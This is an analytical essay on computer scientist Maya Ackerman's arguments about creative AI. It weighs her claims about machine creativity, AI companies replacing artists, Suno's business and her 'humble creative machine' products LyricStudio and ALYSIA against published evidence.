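# Maya Ackerman on AI as Collaborator or Replacement for Human Artists

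## Who is Maya Ackerman, and why does she call machines creative?

Maya Ackerman is a computer scientist at Santa Clara University in California, a singer and pianist, and the chief executive and co-founder of WaveAI, a company that makes songwriting software. She studies generative AI, software that learns patterns from many examples and produces new text, images or music. In her book *Creative Machines*, which Wiley published in October 2025, she criticizes her own industry. Throughout her work, she contrasts AI that does the artist's job with AI that makes the artist better at it. She sells tools that she places in the second group, so she describes what they do for people as a vendor as well as a researcher.

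### From clustering to songwriting

Ackerman wrote her doctorate at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, on the mathematical foundations of cluster analysis, which sorts data into groups of similar items. She returned to music at about the same time. In Kunstig Kunst's *AI, Theory of Mind, and the Rise of Humble Creative Machines* (2025), an interview for a Norwegian podcast, she recalls taking lessons from an opera singer in Waterloo and then performing semi-professionally while she finished the degree. She felt at the time that she ought to keep her music and her research separate.

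In 2014, at a workshop on information theory in San Diego, Ackerman went to a small session of three talks on computational creativity, the research field that studies and builds machines that produce creative work or help people produce it. One of the speakers was Harold Cohen, an artist who had written a program, AARON, that made pictures on its own. Ackerman remembers Cohen "screaming" about people who called the program creative, because he saw himself as the creative one. She took no side, but she was fascinated that a machine painter existed at all and that somebody was thinking about whether it was creative.

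Ackerman moved into the field in 2015. It was tiny, with about 100 academic researchers, according to KQED's October 2025 article *AI Is Coming for the Music Industry. How Will Artists Adapt?* She says her department chair was displeased because the department had hired her for something else.

Her first project took a line of lyrics and proposed different melodies for it. It had no real interface, so the team printed the results on paper in its own notation, which Ackerman deciphered at the piano. She says her songwriting changed almost at once because she could see many more ways to sing the same words. The system became ALYSIA, which The Women in Tech Show's *Computational Creativity with Maya Ackerman* (2018) introduced as a "creative partner" for people writing songs. In late 2017, Ackerman and her colleagues founded WaveAI to build products on this work. Its most successful product,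 LyricStudio, suggests lines to people writing lyrics.

"Partner" here means a co-creative system, one that makes a work together with a person, each contributing and responding to the other. An early example is CUE, a program by the composer David Cope. A composer writes in it as in any notation software and, when stuck or curious, can ask for a note, a phrase or a whole movement. CUE supplies it in the composer's own style, using material from the piece in progress. A song generator such as Suno or Udio, by contrast, can turn a short text description into a finished recording. Ackerman prefers systems like CUE, and UC San Diego's *Beyond the Song Generator* describes student projects that likewise aim at a more responsive and controllable partner for musicians. But "co-creative" covers a wide range, as she admits, from systems that do most of the work and leave the person to touch it up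 to systems that help with only two small spots.

### What "creative" means in her claim

Julia Langkau's handbook chapter *Theories of Creativity* explains that a theory of creativity can start from what makes a person, a process, or a product creative. Ackerman starts from the product. The definition discussed in *Can Machines Be Truly Creative?*, an October 2025 Future of Life Institute interview with her, is output that is novel and valuable. The interview also covers why evolution qualifies as creative. Evolution has no intentions or feelings, but the definition doesn't require them, and evolution meets it by producing new forms that work.

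By this definition, it is easy to conclude that machines are creative. The computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann, in *What is Creativity?* (2023), agrees that if useful new output is all that matters, computers have been creative for decades, but he doesn't think most people are asking about that. Ackerman is more emphatic in SuperDataScience's *Creative Machines*, a podcast interview of November 2025, where she points to Suno and the image generator Midjourney and calls the creativity of machines "undeniable". Given her definition, she is more or less right, because both systems produce new things that some people like. Anyone who disagrees with her therefore has to dispute the definition.

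She also makes a historical argument based on Cope's work. As she tells the story on SuperDataScience, Cope, a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, built a program in the 1980s that wrote music in the style of Bach, Vivaldi and others. People loved the music until they heard that a machine had made it, and then said they had known all along. So researchers ran a "discrimination test", and listeners couldn't tell Bach's music from the machine's.

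Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, did exist, and Cope (1999), in *Facing the Music*, dates its start to 1981. EMI analysed a database of a composer's works, derived rules from it, and used the rules to write new pieces. It also reused what Cope called "signatures", patterns that recur across a composer's works and that he thought important to the style. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Sounds Like Bach*, summarises the method as chopping up and reassembling, under two constraints. Each voice must flow from moment to moment much as voices do in the source pieces, and each fragment must appear in the new piece roughly where such fragments appear in the originals. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece has to fit its neighbours' edges and also make sense in the picture. Unlike Suno, EMI produced scores rather than sound.

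People also seem to have judged the music by its origin. Cope reports that in 1989 a local reviewer reviewed a concert two weeks before it took place, without having heard any of EMI's output. Record companies turned him down because the music was not contemporary or because it was not classical, and a group of computer-music composers decided it was not computer music because it didn't sound like computer music.

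The results of the listening tests are more mixed. The best-known test took place at the University of Oregon in October 1997, according to a New York Times report from that November, which circulated on a mailing list as *Computer composes music*. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in Bach's style: one by Bach, one by EMI and one by her husband, Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. Chris Garcia (2015) reports in *Algorithmic Music*, a history written for the Computer History Museum, that the audience took EMI's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's.

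That result strongly supports Ackerman's claim, but it comes from one audience and three pieces. Hofstadter ran a similar test at many lectures, playing a few short pieces and asking people to vote, and usually about two thirds of the audience picked out the genuine Bach. But at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory faculty mistook an EMI mazurka for Chopin and the Chopin for a computer's work. "They couldn't" is therefore too strong, though musical training didn't reliably help listeners tell the difference. Ackerman is also loose with the history in her 2023 essay *Creative Machines*, which shares its title with the later book. She places Cope in San Diego and mentions his work as an example of generative AI "since the 1950s".

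A deeper problem is that this kind of test measures resemblance, while her definition requires novelty. A listener who mistakes a piece for Bach has mainly shown that it resembles Bach. Cope himself complained that people judged EMI by how well it matched a style rather than by whether the music was good. Hofstadter, as Garcia quotes him, took a little comfort from the fact that EMI "doesn't generate style on its own". Listeners also didn't hear raw output. Cope, a trained composer, writes that he usually rejected pieces that followed their models too closely.

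In 1999 Cope said that he was the composer, "by process of elimination", and he counted more than 6,000 works that would not have existed without the program. This is close to what Cohen was shouting about in San Diego. Yet when Garcia asked him in 2015 whether computers were creative, Cope said yes, "a million times yes", and added: "Creativity is simple; consciousness, intelligence, those are hard." The two answers are consistent if creativity belongs to the output and authorship to whoever started the process. On that reading, though, the pioneers Ackerman cites offer awkward support for the idea that a machine creates by itself.

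### The life behind a song

For many musicians, none of this is relevant. The singer and songwriter Kadhja Bonet, a self-described "AI hater", explained why in KQED's *AI-Generated Music Is Here. How Are Artists Adapting?*, a podcast first broadcast on 14 November 2025. She listed what goes into writing a song, including films and books, recent conversations and that morning's walk. She said that feeding a system three favourite songs and seeing what comes out can't "scratch the surface" of that. On this view, a song is valuable because it comes from the songwriter's life, and a machine has no such experience to draw on.

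Hofstadter had the same worry, but as a listener who had been moved by the machine's music. He played through EMI's Chopin imitation at his own piano and found it nostalgic, a little Polish, and not at all empty. He could not see how such music came from a program that had "never lived a moment of life". If EMI could go on doing this, he thought, he would have to reconsider everything he believed he had heard in Chopin. Cope dismissed this as a "shamelessly romantic notion" and thought that any soul he heard in music was his own.

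Ackerman is gentler. She was answering Jon Krohn, the SuperDataScience host, rather than Bonet, but the question was the same. She conceded that most of the time there is authentic emotion behind a piece of art, and that this is a big part of why people love art. But in professional work, she said, a composer with 12 hours to write a commissioned soundtrack will get it done whether or not the feeling is there. A photographer friend of hers makes up the stories behind his pictures because galleries insist on them. So she wants people to separate the product from the process, and to notice when they are criticising the process.

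This distinction is useful because people do confuse two different complaints, that a song is generic and that nobody lived what it describes. Xania Monet, an AI-generated R&B singer, attracts both. KQED's presenters find the music generic, but the lyrics come from a poet, Telisha Jones, who says she writes all of them herself and then uses Suno to turn them into songs. We need something like Ackerman's distinction to see that Bonet's objection applies much more to the voice and arrangement than to the lyrics.

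Her two examples don't answer Bonet, though. The composer on a deadline may feel nothing for the film, but still brings to it decades of listening, reading and talking to people. Bonet was describing that accumulated experience, not the composer's sincerity on the day. The photographer example, if anything, supports Bonet, because it shows that a work's origin affects its worth. Galleries demand a story because buyers care where a picture came from, and the invented story works only while buyers believe it.

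*Synthetic Disenchantment* (2025), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives a philosophical version of this reply. It argues that the value of a creative work depends on its causal history. Creation is a relation between a creator and the thing created, the essay says, and appreciating a work as creative partly means appreciating that someone's action brought it about. This complicates the word "valuable" in Ackerman's own definition, because a work has to be valuable to somebody. If listeners value a song partly for who made it and why, then their judgement of the song already depends on its origin, and she can't separate the two as cleanly as she would like. The people in her story who stopped liking Cope's music when they learned its source may have been prejudiced, or they may have found out that something they had valued was not there.

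Ackerman doesn't need to win this argument outright. She complains of a "wild oscillation" in how people talk about AI, between the claim that musicians and artists are finished and the claim that machines are not really creative, and she rejects both. Denying that machines are creative would undercut her own work, because a machine with no ideas to offer would be useless as a partner, and the whole appeal of her first melody program was that it came up with tunes she had not thought of. A useful partner only has to be creative in the product sense, whatever one decides about lived experience.

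Ackerman disputes the claim that artists are finished. She says people are far more capable than today's machines and nowhere near the top of their own creativity, so both can advance together if engineers design the machines to raise people up. Her evidence that people are more capable is thin. She tells Krohn that people on certain psychedelics can generate images in their minds faster, and more amazing ones, than any image model. But it may not matter much who is more capable, because a machine's ability to write a song doesn't settle whether people should stop writing them, or what a company should build the machine to do. "I don't care if other things and machines can also make music," she tells him; she wants to sing and play the piano regardless. That is a good answer for anyone who makes music for its own sake, but for musicians who have to sell their music, a great deal still depends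 on what companies decide to build.

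## Why does she say AI companies set out to replace artists, and is she right?

Ackerman now says that AI companies chose to build machines that replace artists. Between 2023 and 2025, her complaint changed from imitation to greed, and the two problems need rather different remedies.

### From imitation to greed

When Ackerman wrote her February 2023 essay for Santa Clara University, ChatGPT was little more than two months old, and imitation bothered her most. Companies had released image generators, such as OpenAI's DALL-E, that could copy the style of almost any artist a user named. She wrote that in academia she had never seen a system built to imitate a living artist unless that artist had built it. Her claim was limited to living artists, and Cope's program had imitated Bach and Chopin. She already wanted the industry to work alongside artists instead of competing with them, but she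 didn't accuse anyone of setting out to replace them.

Two years later, talking to Kunstig Kunst, she was almost friendly toward the companies. She said she pays for Midjourney and loves it, and that she had "so much respect" for what Suno and Udio had made. When the host asked why such tools give people so little control, she put it down to "just a way of thinking about things". She said people assume an image generator has to work the way it does because they have never seen one that works differently. She thought engineers could solve the technical problem, but companies lacked the will to spend serious money on it.

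In October 2025, Ackerman told KQED about a fight against a "greedy, capitalistic morality". She said on its podcast that musicians feel AI has come to take over from them because companies designed this particular AI to do that. A month later, she told SuperDataScience that another cause was science fiction, which had convinced investors that they should want an all-knowing machine. She said investment funds had mostly been picking a career and trying to replace it with AI.

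Her evidence is mainly her own experience of raising money. She says investors ignored the field when WaveAI started in 2017 because they didn't believe it was real. By her account, WaveAI reached millions of users with LyricStudio, but when investors became interested in late 2022, "they wanted to replace musicians". The show notes to another interview with her, AI-Curious' *The Complicated Intersection of AI and Creativity*, also describe tools for helping creators as underfunded. A source with less at stake, Duke University's *When the studio lets the algorithm in*, calls human-centred music generation rare in a market that text-to-music systems dominate.

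Ackerman dealt with these investors directly, so her testimony carries some weight, but she is also a founder who was competing for their money. Market size could explain what she saw. Far more people would like to have a song than to write one, so an investor with no opinion about musicians might still back a song generator over a lyric assistant.

Her two explanations are also in tension. If tools that give users control would earn more, as she argues, then greedy investors should want them. She does say that investors have been slow to see where the money is, which could explain why they don't, but then the problem is more their lack of information than their morals.

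### What the companies and their investors say

Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, says the company launched "to let the world feel the joy of making music", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno* (February 2026). In 2024, its founders told The Information that the technology could help artists in the long run, for example by generating music from a hummed melody or a tapped beat. When Suno raised $250 million in November 2025, it promised "more sophisticated tools for professionals" and better experiences for casual users, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno just raised $250m at a $2.45bn valuation*.

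These statements are weak evidence, because a company in court with record labels is unlikely to announce that it means to replace their artists. Its investors have been more candid. Amy Wu Martin, a partner at Menlo Ventures, led that round and explained her reasoning to Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter*. She makes songs on Suno for her son. She thinks that when a song costs almost nothing to make, people will make songs for their own enjoyment, without seeking an audience or a career. Lazarus compares this to cooking dinner at home without trying to become a chef. On this view, the customer is someone who would otherwise have made nothing or listened to somebody else's song, rather than a label trying to avoid paying a singer.

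Wu Martin's colleague C.C. Gong wrote in February 2026 that she had moved most of her listening to Suno because she was tired of Spotify's recommendations. Music Business Worldwide's *An open letter to Suno's Mikey Shulman* used this against Suno, whose defence in court depends partly on its music not being a replacement for existing music. An earlier investor, Antonio Rodriguez, said he probably wouldn't have backed Suno if it had already signed deals with labels, because he thought it needed to build the product "without the constraints". He was talking about licences, though, and someone can be careless about paying for music without wanting to get rid of musicians.

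Shulman once suggested on a podcast that most people "don't enjoy" making music because it takes so much time and practice. He has since said he wishes he had chosen different words, according to Music In Africa's *Suno CEO revises comments on music creation, outlines AI platform plans*. The remark comes close to what Ackerman objects to, but he was proposing to remove the amateur's work of learning an instrument or mastering production software.

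Ackerman overstates AI companies' intent to replace artists. Suno's investors describe a product that lets customers get a song without needing a musician. That does not amount to a plan to put musicians out of work, though the effect on a session singer may be the same.

Joey La Neve DeFrancesco, who plays in the punk band Downtown Boys and co-founded United Musicians and Allied Workers, sees a different motive. He told KQED that the companies profiting from musicians have always tried to devalue their labour, and that an AI artist appeals to them because it can't complain or join a union. This explains more convincingly who wants to replace artists. A label saves money when it has no singer to pay, whereas Suno collects the same subscription whether its user is a casual listener or a professional songwriter.

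Ackerman is more convincing when she says that the technology didn't force companies to try to replace artists. Udio started as a song generator much like Suno. It then settled with Universal and Warner, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026), and by March 2026 it was becoming a service for remixing existing songs. A company that can change its product this much under commercial pressure could presumably have built something else from the start.

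### Xania Monet's lyricist and her missing band

Telisha Jones makes Xania Monet songs by giving Suno her lyrics and a short description, such as slow R&B with light guitar and heavy drums. Suno generates several versions, and she writes further prompts until she has one she likes. Kristin Robinson, who covers AI for Billboard, explains in Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026) that Jones doesn't really know how to turn a poem into a finished song herself. In September 2025 Hallwood Media, until then a label for human artists, signed the act for a reported $3 million, and Jones receives the royalties.

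Suno does much of what Ackerman wants from a machine, because it lets Jones put what she has to say into a form she couldn't reach alone. But it also does what Ackerman fears, because Jones didn't need singers, guitarists or producers to make the record. It is hard to see how a designer could keep the benefit and remove the harm, because the benefit to Jones is that she doesn't need a band.

How much human singers lost depends on what Jones and Hallwood would have done otherwise. If Jones would have kept writing poems, no singer lost a booking, though singers now have one more act to compete with. But if Hallwood would have spent the money on a human singer, that singer lost a career-making contract.

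Kadhja Bonet's worry about Monet is political. "They've created a woman who can't say no," she told KQED, meaning a Black artist whom a label can rely on never to speak up for Black rights. Jones can speak up, and she went on CBS to let people know there was a real person behind Monet. But another label could sign an AI singer with no poet behind it.

Like Jones, most people who use Suno give it their own lyrics or a recorded voice memo before describing the style they want, according to Forbes. Robinson says a "shocking number" of professional songwriters and producers have told her, mostly off the record, that they use it in writing sessions. The producer Timbaland compares it to an assistant who rearranges his drums in ways he would never have thought of. Ackerman tends to sort products into those that replace people and those that help them, but whether Suno replaces or helps depends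 on who is using it and which part of the song they hand over.

### Do people leave when they have no control?

Much of Ackerman's case is addressed to businesses, and it doesn't depend on their caring about ethics. A person types a prompt and gets something impressive that isn't quite what they wanted. They try to change it, and the system changes it in its own way. After a while they feel they aren't really doing anything, so the result doesn't feel like theirs. They come back once or twice for fun and then stop. She says this is why generative AI is notorious for "one hit wonders" with low retention, meaning few users keep coming back.

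ChatGPT is her counterexample. Its predecessor GPT-2 could continue a line of text with a paragraph, but users couldn't explain what they wanted or work on the paragraph with it. OpenAI then invested heavily in making its models respond to people, and ChatGPT "blew up". She thinks its most devoted users stay because they can collaborate with it, and that some become better writers that way.

The musicians she is talking about do exist. Steinar Jeffs, who hosts Kunstig Kunst, told her he wants to decide which frequency to cut from the snare drum on the second bridge. He and his students get the most out of song generators when they use them as a library of samples, because then they can control what happens afterwards.

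As a business, though, Suno has done very well so far despite the lack of control. It reported 1 million subscribers in November 2025 and 2 million by February 2026, when its subscription income was running at $300 million a year. That works out at $12.50 a month per subscriber, not far above the $10 price of its cheaper plan, so most of the money probably comes from ordinary users. Actual revenue for 2025 was about $150 million, according to The Next Web's *Suno raises at a $5.4bn valuation*. In June 2026 investors put in more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, over twice the previous one.

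Yet Suno's retention figures look much as Ackerman would predict. Suno said in an investor presentation, which Billboard obtained, that about 25% of its paying subscribers remain after 30 days. Radio X, which carries Billboard's account, also gives weekly retention of 78% for subscribers and 39% for all users. Suno evidently grew by recruiting new subscribers faster than it lost old ones. More than 100 million people have tried it, and about one in fifty pays.

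That kind of growth can run out. In late November 2026 the Chinese financial site CFi.CN was still reporting just over 2 million subscribers and about $300 million in annual revenue for Suno, the same figures as in February. Suno may not have published new ones, since Wu Martin said in July that the company had grown fourfold since Menlo invested. Goldman (2026), in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, doubts that making songs will become a daily habit like using Spotify or ChatGPT. None of this proves that a lack of control drives people away. Many apps lose most of the people who try them, and Ackerman gives no retention figures for LyricStudio for comparison.

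Her argument is weakest where it moves from control to authorship. Goldman reports that, according to Suno, people use it to turn family text threads into songs, leave songs for relatives from hospice care, and make songs around the memories of someone with dementia. A dying man who has Suno sing to his daughter has almost no control over the chords, but he seems unlikely to think of the song as somebody else's. People can feel that a song is theirs because of who it is for and what it is about, and one such song may be all they need. In that case, low retention would be a problem for Suno's investors, but it wouldn't mean the tool had failed to give users what they wanted.

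The comparison with ChatGPT is shaky too. Between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, OpenAI changed how people interact with its models, but it also made them vastly larger. Ackerman herself says in the same SuperDataScience interview that the big leap in recent AI was "size and money", including money for marketing. ChatGPT may have succeeded because of the interaction, because of size and marketing, or both, so she can't use it as proof that collaboration sells without showing that size and marketing weren't enough.

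She does have one good piece of evidence from the song generators. She says Suno learned that its best users are people who actually want to make music, and that it became more interactive as a result. Suno has since added more features for these users. *How's Suno doing these days?* (2026), from New Market Pitch, a seller of market research, lists a studio product, voice recording, advanced editing and stems, the separate tracks for each voice or instrument. According to TBPN Digest's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman* (2026), users have been able to sing into Suno since March 2026 and get music in something like their own voice, and musicians can upload reference tracks to steer the result.

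But in February 2025 she had compared adding control to a finished model with trying to rescue a dish after cooking it, and said, "Forget about it." Nine months later she cited Suno as a sign of progress, though it was doing more or less that. If Suno's new tools work well, they support her view of what serious users want but weaken her claim that companies can't add control to a finished model.

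Ackerman also told SuperDataScience that if every firm uses AI to replace its workers, there will be no workers left and "the entire economy collapses". Her reasoning seems to be that workers are also customers. One firm gains by cutting its wage bill, but if all firms do it, nobody has wages to spend on what they sell.

This makes sense as a description of a trap, but "collapse" doesn't follow. The machines would still produce goods, and their owners would receive the income. Whether other people could buy anything would depend on taxes, public payments and how widely ownership was spread. So the danger is real, but it concerns who gets the income. The argument is also a poor one to put to a music company. Musicians are a tiny fraction of music buyers, so a label that stopped hiring them would lose very few customers.

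### The oracle and the average answer

Ackerman uses "oracle" to mean an AI designed or treated as an all-knowing source of the one right answer. She thinks this ideal is hopeless even for facts, because no mind is infallible, and harmful for art. She describes creative work as a search. The next line of a lyric could go billions of ways, and machines are very good at finding lines that are unusual but still work. She calls such output divergent. An oracle produces convergent output, the safe and familiar answer, which is fine for looking up a date but ruins a song. She says OpenAI, Microsoft and Google could easily build for divergence, since WaveAI managed it with three people, but "it's just not their goal"; they want to replace search engines.

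This fits chatbots better than song generators, because people don't use song generators to find out what's true. AI songs can be formulaic for simpler reasons. Robinson finds that they do well in country and gospel, where chords and song structures tend to follow familiar patterns, and the French streaming service Deezer says that 97% of listeners can't tell AI songs from human ones. A company that wants hits has a reason to stay near the average, whether or not science fiction influenced it.

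Ackerman credits ChatGPT's success to alignment training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and behave as its makers intend. But in her Future of Life Institute interview, she also argues that alignment can make a machine less creative. These claims are in tension, though both can be true. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and chooses among the likelier ones. In a common form of alignment training, people compare answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This teaches the model to do what it is asked. If people also tend to prefer familiar phrasing, the training makes strange answers rarer, even for requests that have no right answer.

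In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues measured how similar models' answers have become, using 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. They also asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell mainly into two clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. This is worse than what Ackerman describes, because a writer who is tired of one company's clichés will find the same ones in its competitors' models. But it doesn't show that alignment training caused the similarity, since the models also learned from much of the same text.

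In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu, Chong and colleagues found that people who rate answers systematically favour typical text. They argue that models pick up this preference in training, which makes their output less varied. They tried a remedy that requires no retraining. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five and the probability of each. In creative writing, such requests made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as plain requests did, with no loss of accuracy or safety.

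This result supports Ackerman's suspicion that training narrows what a model offers, and her belief that the problem isn't especially hard to fix. But she also says that makers have to plan for creativity from the beginning, in how they build the model. The makers here had not done this, yet rewording the request was enough to restore much of the variety.

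## What is a humble creative machine, and how does it leave the artist in control?

As an alternative, Ackerman proposes a "humble creative machine", a creative AI that holds back its own ability in order to raise the user's. Speaking to Kunstig Kunst, she compared it to a brilliant person who teaches a class or manages a team. Such people could show off all day, but their job is to make others better, so the good ones "pull their genius back a little bit". We get annoyed with people who can't do this, however brilliant they are, and she thinks today's AI has the same fault.

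Ackerman says a humble creative machine must keep the person "in the driver's seat" during the work and should leave them more capable afterwards, even when they aren't using it. If a friend called Alex makes her a more creative songwriter, she says, she stays more creative even if she never sees Alex again. She thinks some AI products, like a bad partner, encourage you to depend on them.

A tool can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. A rhyming dictionary leaves a songwriter in full control but may teach her very little. A strict singing teacher improves a pupil's singing by choosing the exercise and interrupting every other bar, which leaves the pupil little control. The comparison with a teacher therefore supports the demand that the machine improve the artist's skills much better than the demand that it leave the artist in control.

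"Driver's seat" is also ambiguous. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers, separates agency from control. Agency means setting out to do something and feeling that you are directing it, while control means the commands and adjustments you use to do it. Telisha Jones has plenty of agency when she gives Suno a poem and picks the version she likes, but little control over the guitar part. Ackerman wants artists to have both, though most of her complaints are about control.

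Ackerman counts some uses of ChatGPT as humble. When she writes prose, she can use it to try out styles, ask for changes to a passage or get ideas for titles while staying in charge. She doesn't think ChatGPT works this way for lyrics. The term therefore describes a way of working more than a type of product, although it also serves as a sales label. A workshop listing on NVIDIA's site, for example, calls LyricStudio a "humble creative machine".

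### A sunny December day, one line at a time

A LyricStudio user first chooses a genre and some topics. In CreativeLive's *AI Lyrics with Lyric Studio Part 1 Verse 1*, the presenter picks pop, then love and joy. The writing space takes up most of the next screen, and one-line suggestions appear at the side, based on the topics and everything the user has written so far. The user can take a line, change it or ignore the suggestions completely. Ackerman thinks the freedom to ignore them is essential, because a writer who has got going on a song shouldn't have to keep thinking about the AI. Her users tell her that one line can be enough to get them writing two thirds of a song on their own.

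Ackerman's example is a song about a sunny December day in California that brings back a childhood experience. Suppose the songwriter types "Seventy degrees and there are lights on the palms". The suggestions might include a line about missing snow, another about sleigh bells on the radio, and "I peel an orange and I'm eight years old". The songwriter takes the third but changes the orange to a tangerine, because her grandfather always had one in his coat. None of the suggestions mentioned a grandfather, but the song is now about him, and she writes the next six lines without looking at the suggestions at the side of the page.

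A chatbot given the same idea returns two verses, a chorus and a bridge. They may be good, but the draft already specifies what the memory was, who was in it and where the chorus falls, so the writer is editing a song instead of writing one. Ackerman compares the chatbot to a friend who hears your idea and writes the whole song on the spot, in which case "you're not really writing together."

The writer could ask the chatbot for one line at a time. LyricStudio makes that the default, and Ackerman says it runs on a language model that WaveAI built from scratch for lyrics. The default matters because most people use a product the way it first appears, but a competitor could quickly copy it.

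WaveAI has also relaxed it. Around the start of 2023, Ackerman said in Music Business Worldwide's interview *As ChatGPT sets the internet aflame, will AI write the lyrics* that, by design, there was "absolutely no way for it to function independently". By February 2025, she described an option to draft something longer for people who want help getting started. Dataconomy's *Lyric Studio*, a product listing updated in April 2026, describes a Magic Draft feature that generates verses and choruses. The feature is optional, and a beginner facing an empty page may need it, but it does roughly what the overeager friend does. WaveAI presumably added it because users wanted it.

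### ALYSIA and its dial

The technology began with melodies. *Algorithmic Songwriting with ALYSIA* (Ackerman and Loker, 2016) describes a program trained on the vocal lines and lyrics of just 24 pop songs. One model predicted how long each note should last, and another predicted its pitch as a step of the scale. They worked through a lyric syllable by syllable, using information such as the strength of the beat, the rarity of the word and the five previous notes. On notes held back from training, the rhythm model matched the real song 86.79% of the time and the pitch model 72.28%. These figures measure how well the program predicted existing pop songs, not whether it could write good new ones.

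The user supplied the words and usually asked for 15 to 30 melodies per line. Ackerman and Loker kept three to ten of these and fitted them together by trial and error. They found nearly all the suggestions reasonable, so they chose by taste. One song, "Everywhere", took about two hours to write.

ALYSIA also had a setting for how adventurous its melodies should be. For each note, the model gave every option a probability. The program then drew from those options one or more times and kept whichever came up most often, with ties going to the likelier note. Fewer draws give stranger melodies. If one note has a 70% chance and the other has 30%, a single draw picks the less likely note 30% of the time. With four draws, that note has to come up at least three times to be chosen, which happens only about 8% of the time.

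Here the user could choose between convergent and divergent output, a choice Ackerman says chatbot makers get wrong. For the first song, she and Loker used a single draw, and the rhythms varied so much that they had to adjust some by hand. For the next two songs, they had to make the output more predictable, using four draws for rhythm and two for pitch, to get something they could use without repairs.

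MelodyStudio, a current WaveAI product, suggests melodies and chord progressions. Ackerman told SuperDataScience that some artists rely on it for every line, while others take one riff and write the rest themselves.

Ackerman was also less firmly in favor of collaboration in 2016 than she is now. In their paper that year, she and Loker wrote that they aspired to create "autonomous songwriters" and planned to pursue both autonomous and co-creative systems. They argued that people would still want the co-creative kind, because cooking is a different pleasure from eating. But they thought the two kinds had much the same technical goals, and noted that ALYSIA could already produce a complete melody if the user accepted its first suggestion for every line.

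### Does control have to come first?

That makes it harder to accept Ackerman's current view that makers have to design control into a model from the beginning. Her example is Midjourney, which she says gets her requests to modify a picture wrong more than half the time. Midjourney later added inpainting, which lets a user regenerate only a marked area, but she still finds it difficult to use. She contrasts such models with a baby, who learns everything by interacting with the world. She says AI companies make the model smart first and only then discover that users keep asking for things.

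When Kunstig Kunst's host asked how she would build such a model, Ackerman said WaveAI had worked out an approach but that it was "definitely confidential". A small company has good reason to keep its methods secret, but outsiders can't tell whether WaveAI's models differ from ordinary ones or only have an interface designed to give the artist more control.

The public evidence mostly goes against Ackerman. ALYSIA could work with a person or without one, depending on how people used it. ChatGPT, her own counterexample, became interactive through alignment training, which OpenAI applied to a language model it had already built. This suggests that adding control to a finished model is not as hopeless as she says.

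Newer editing tools have also made some of her complaints out of date. In the November 2025 SuperDataScience interview, she said that an image model can't change the colour of a hat when asked. Jon Krohn replied that when he needed to correct the title on a thumbnail, Gemini kept everything else intact but misspelled "accelerated" through half a dozen attempts. ChatGPT then got it right immediately. Google had already released an image model that August, promoted partly for its ability to make local changes like these. In music, Suno's separate tracks now let a producer fix the snare drum in other software, which is most of what Kunstig Kunst's host wanted.

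Playing together in real time is much harder. Tornike Karchkhadze, a musician who has just finished a doctorate at UC San Diego, says a prompt is fine if you want a surprise for a friend's birthday, but a musician has a vision of how the music must sound. He and his colleagues built a system that accompanies a live player. It has to respond to what the musician is playing and anticipate where the performance is going, and he doesn't claim to have solved that. His fellow student Zachary Novack has made music models small and fast enough to respond to controls such as pitch and volume during a performance. One of these models, trained on whale sounds, accompanied a cello and behaved a little like a strange echo effect.

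This work fits Ackerman's argument better, because redesigning the interface can't make a slow model keep time with a cellist. But Novack, too, was adapting existing open-source models.

Ackerman's claim that people like control is better supported. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 papers on co-creative systems for artistic work and found that high user control went with greater satisfaction, trust and sense of ownership over the result. The same seems to hold for songwriting. Kim, Lee and Donahue (2025) report that *Amuse*, their tool for turning a songwriter's source material into chord suggestions, increased users' sense of agency. Yoshida, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 10 experienced lyricists before designing *CoLyricist* around the stages of lyric writing, starting with the theme. They argue that tools that ignore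 those stages are hard to fit into a writer's practice.

But giving the artist more control doesn't always improve the work. Singh and colleagues' review describes Lode Encoder, a system for designing game levels that deliberately leaves out the usual editing tools. Designers can only paint with pieces of levels that the AI has generated, a restriction meant to push them toward ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had.

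### Do people write better afterwards?

Ackerman's favourite thing about LyricStudio is that it "makes you into a better pen and paper songwriter". This is her most important claim about her own product, because it would separate a humble machine from a merely pleasant one. She offers company figures and stories in support.

*AI Songwriting Assistant LyricStudio Has Collaborated on More Than a Million Songs* (2022) reported that LyricStudio had hundreds of thousands of users that August. A few months later, Music Business Worldwide reported that over a million people had made over a million songs with it, and gave the company's estimate that at least 15% of users were professionals. If those totals are even roughly right, users had made about one song each on average, which is not much practice.

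The stories are better, but they show what people made with AI rather than whether it improved their own skills. The rapper Curtiss King had a number one album on the US iTunes chart with lyrics he wrote using LyricStudio, and told Ackerman it was like lightning in a bottle. Her friend James Morgan wanted to write an Italian aria but played no instrument and spoke no Italian. She and her colleagues built him a small system trained on Puccini, and after a couple of months he had written an aria about a World of Warcraft character riding a dragon. It is wonderful that they made this possible, but to pass Ackerman's own test, Morgan would have to be better at writing the next aria without the system.

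The closest thing to a study of her products is *Co-Creative Songwriting for Bereavement Support* (Cheatley, Ackerman and colleagues, 2020), which looked at ALYSIA, by then a phone app that helped with lyrics, melodies and singing. The researchers watched three bereaved people use it to write a song about the person they had lost, then interviewed them. One woman was surprised by how much control she had. A man who had lost his spouse took every line of his lyrics from the app's suggestions, and said they made him think about things he hadn't realised he was thinking about. His experience is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must write the words themselves to express anything.

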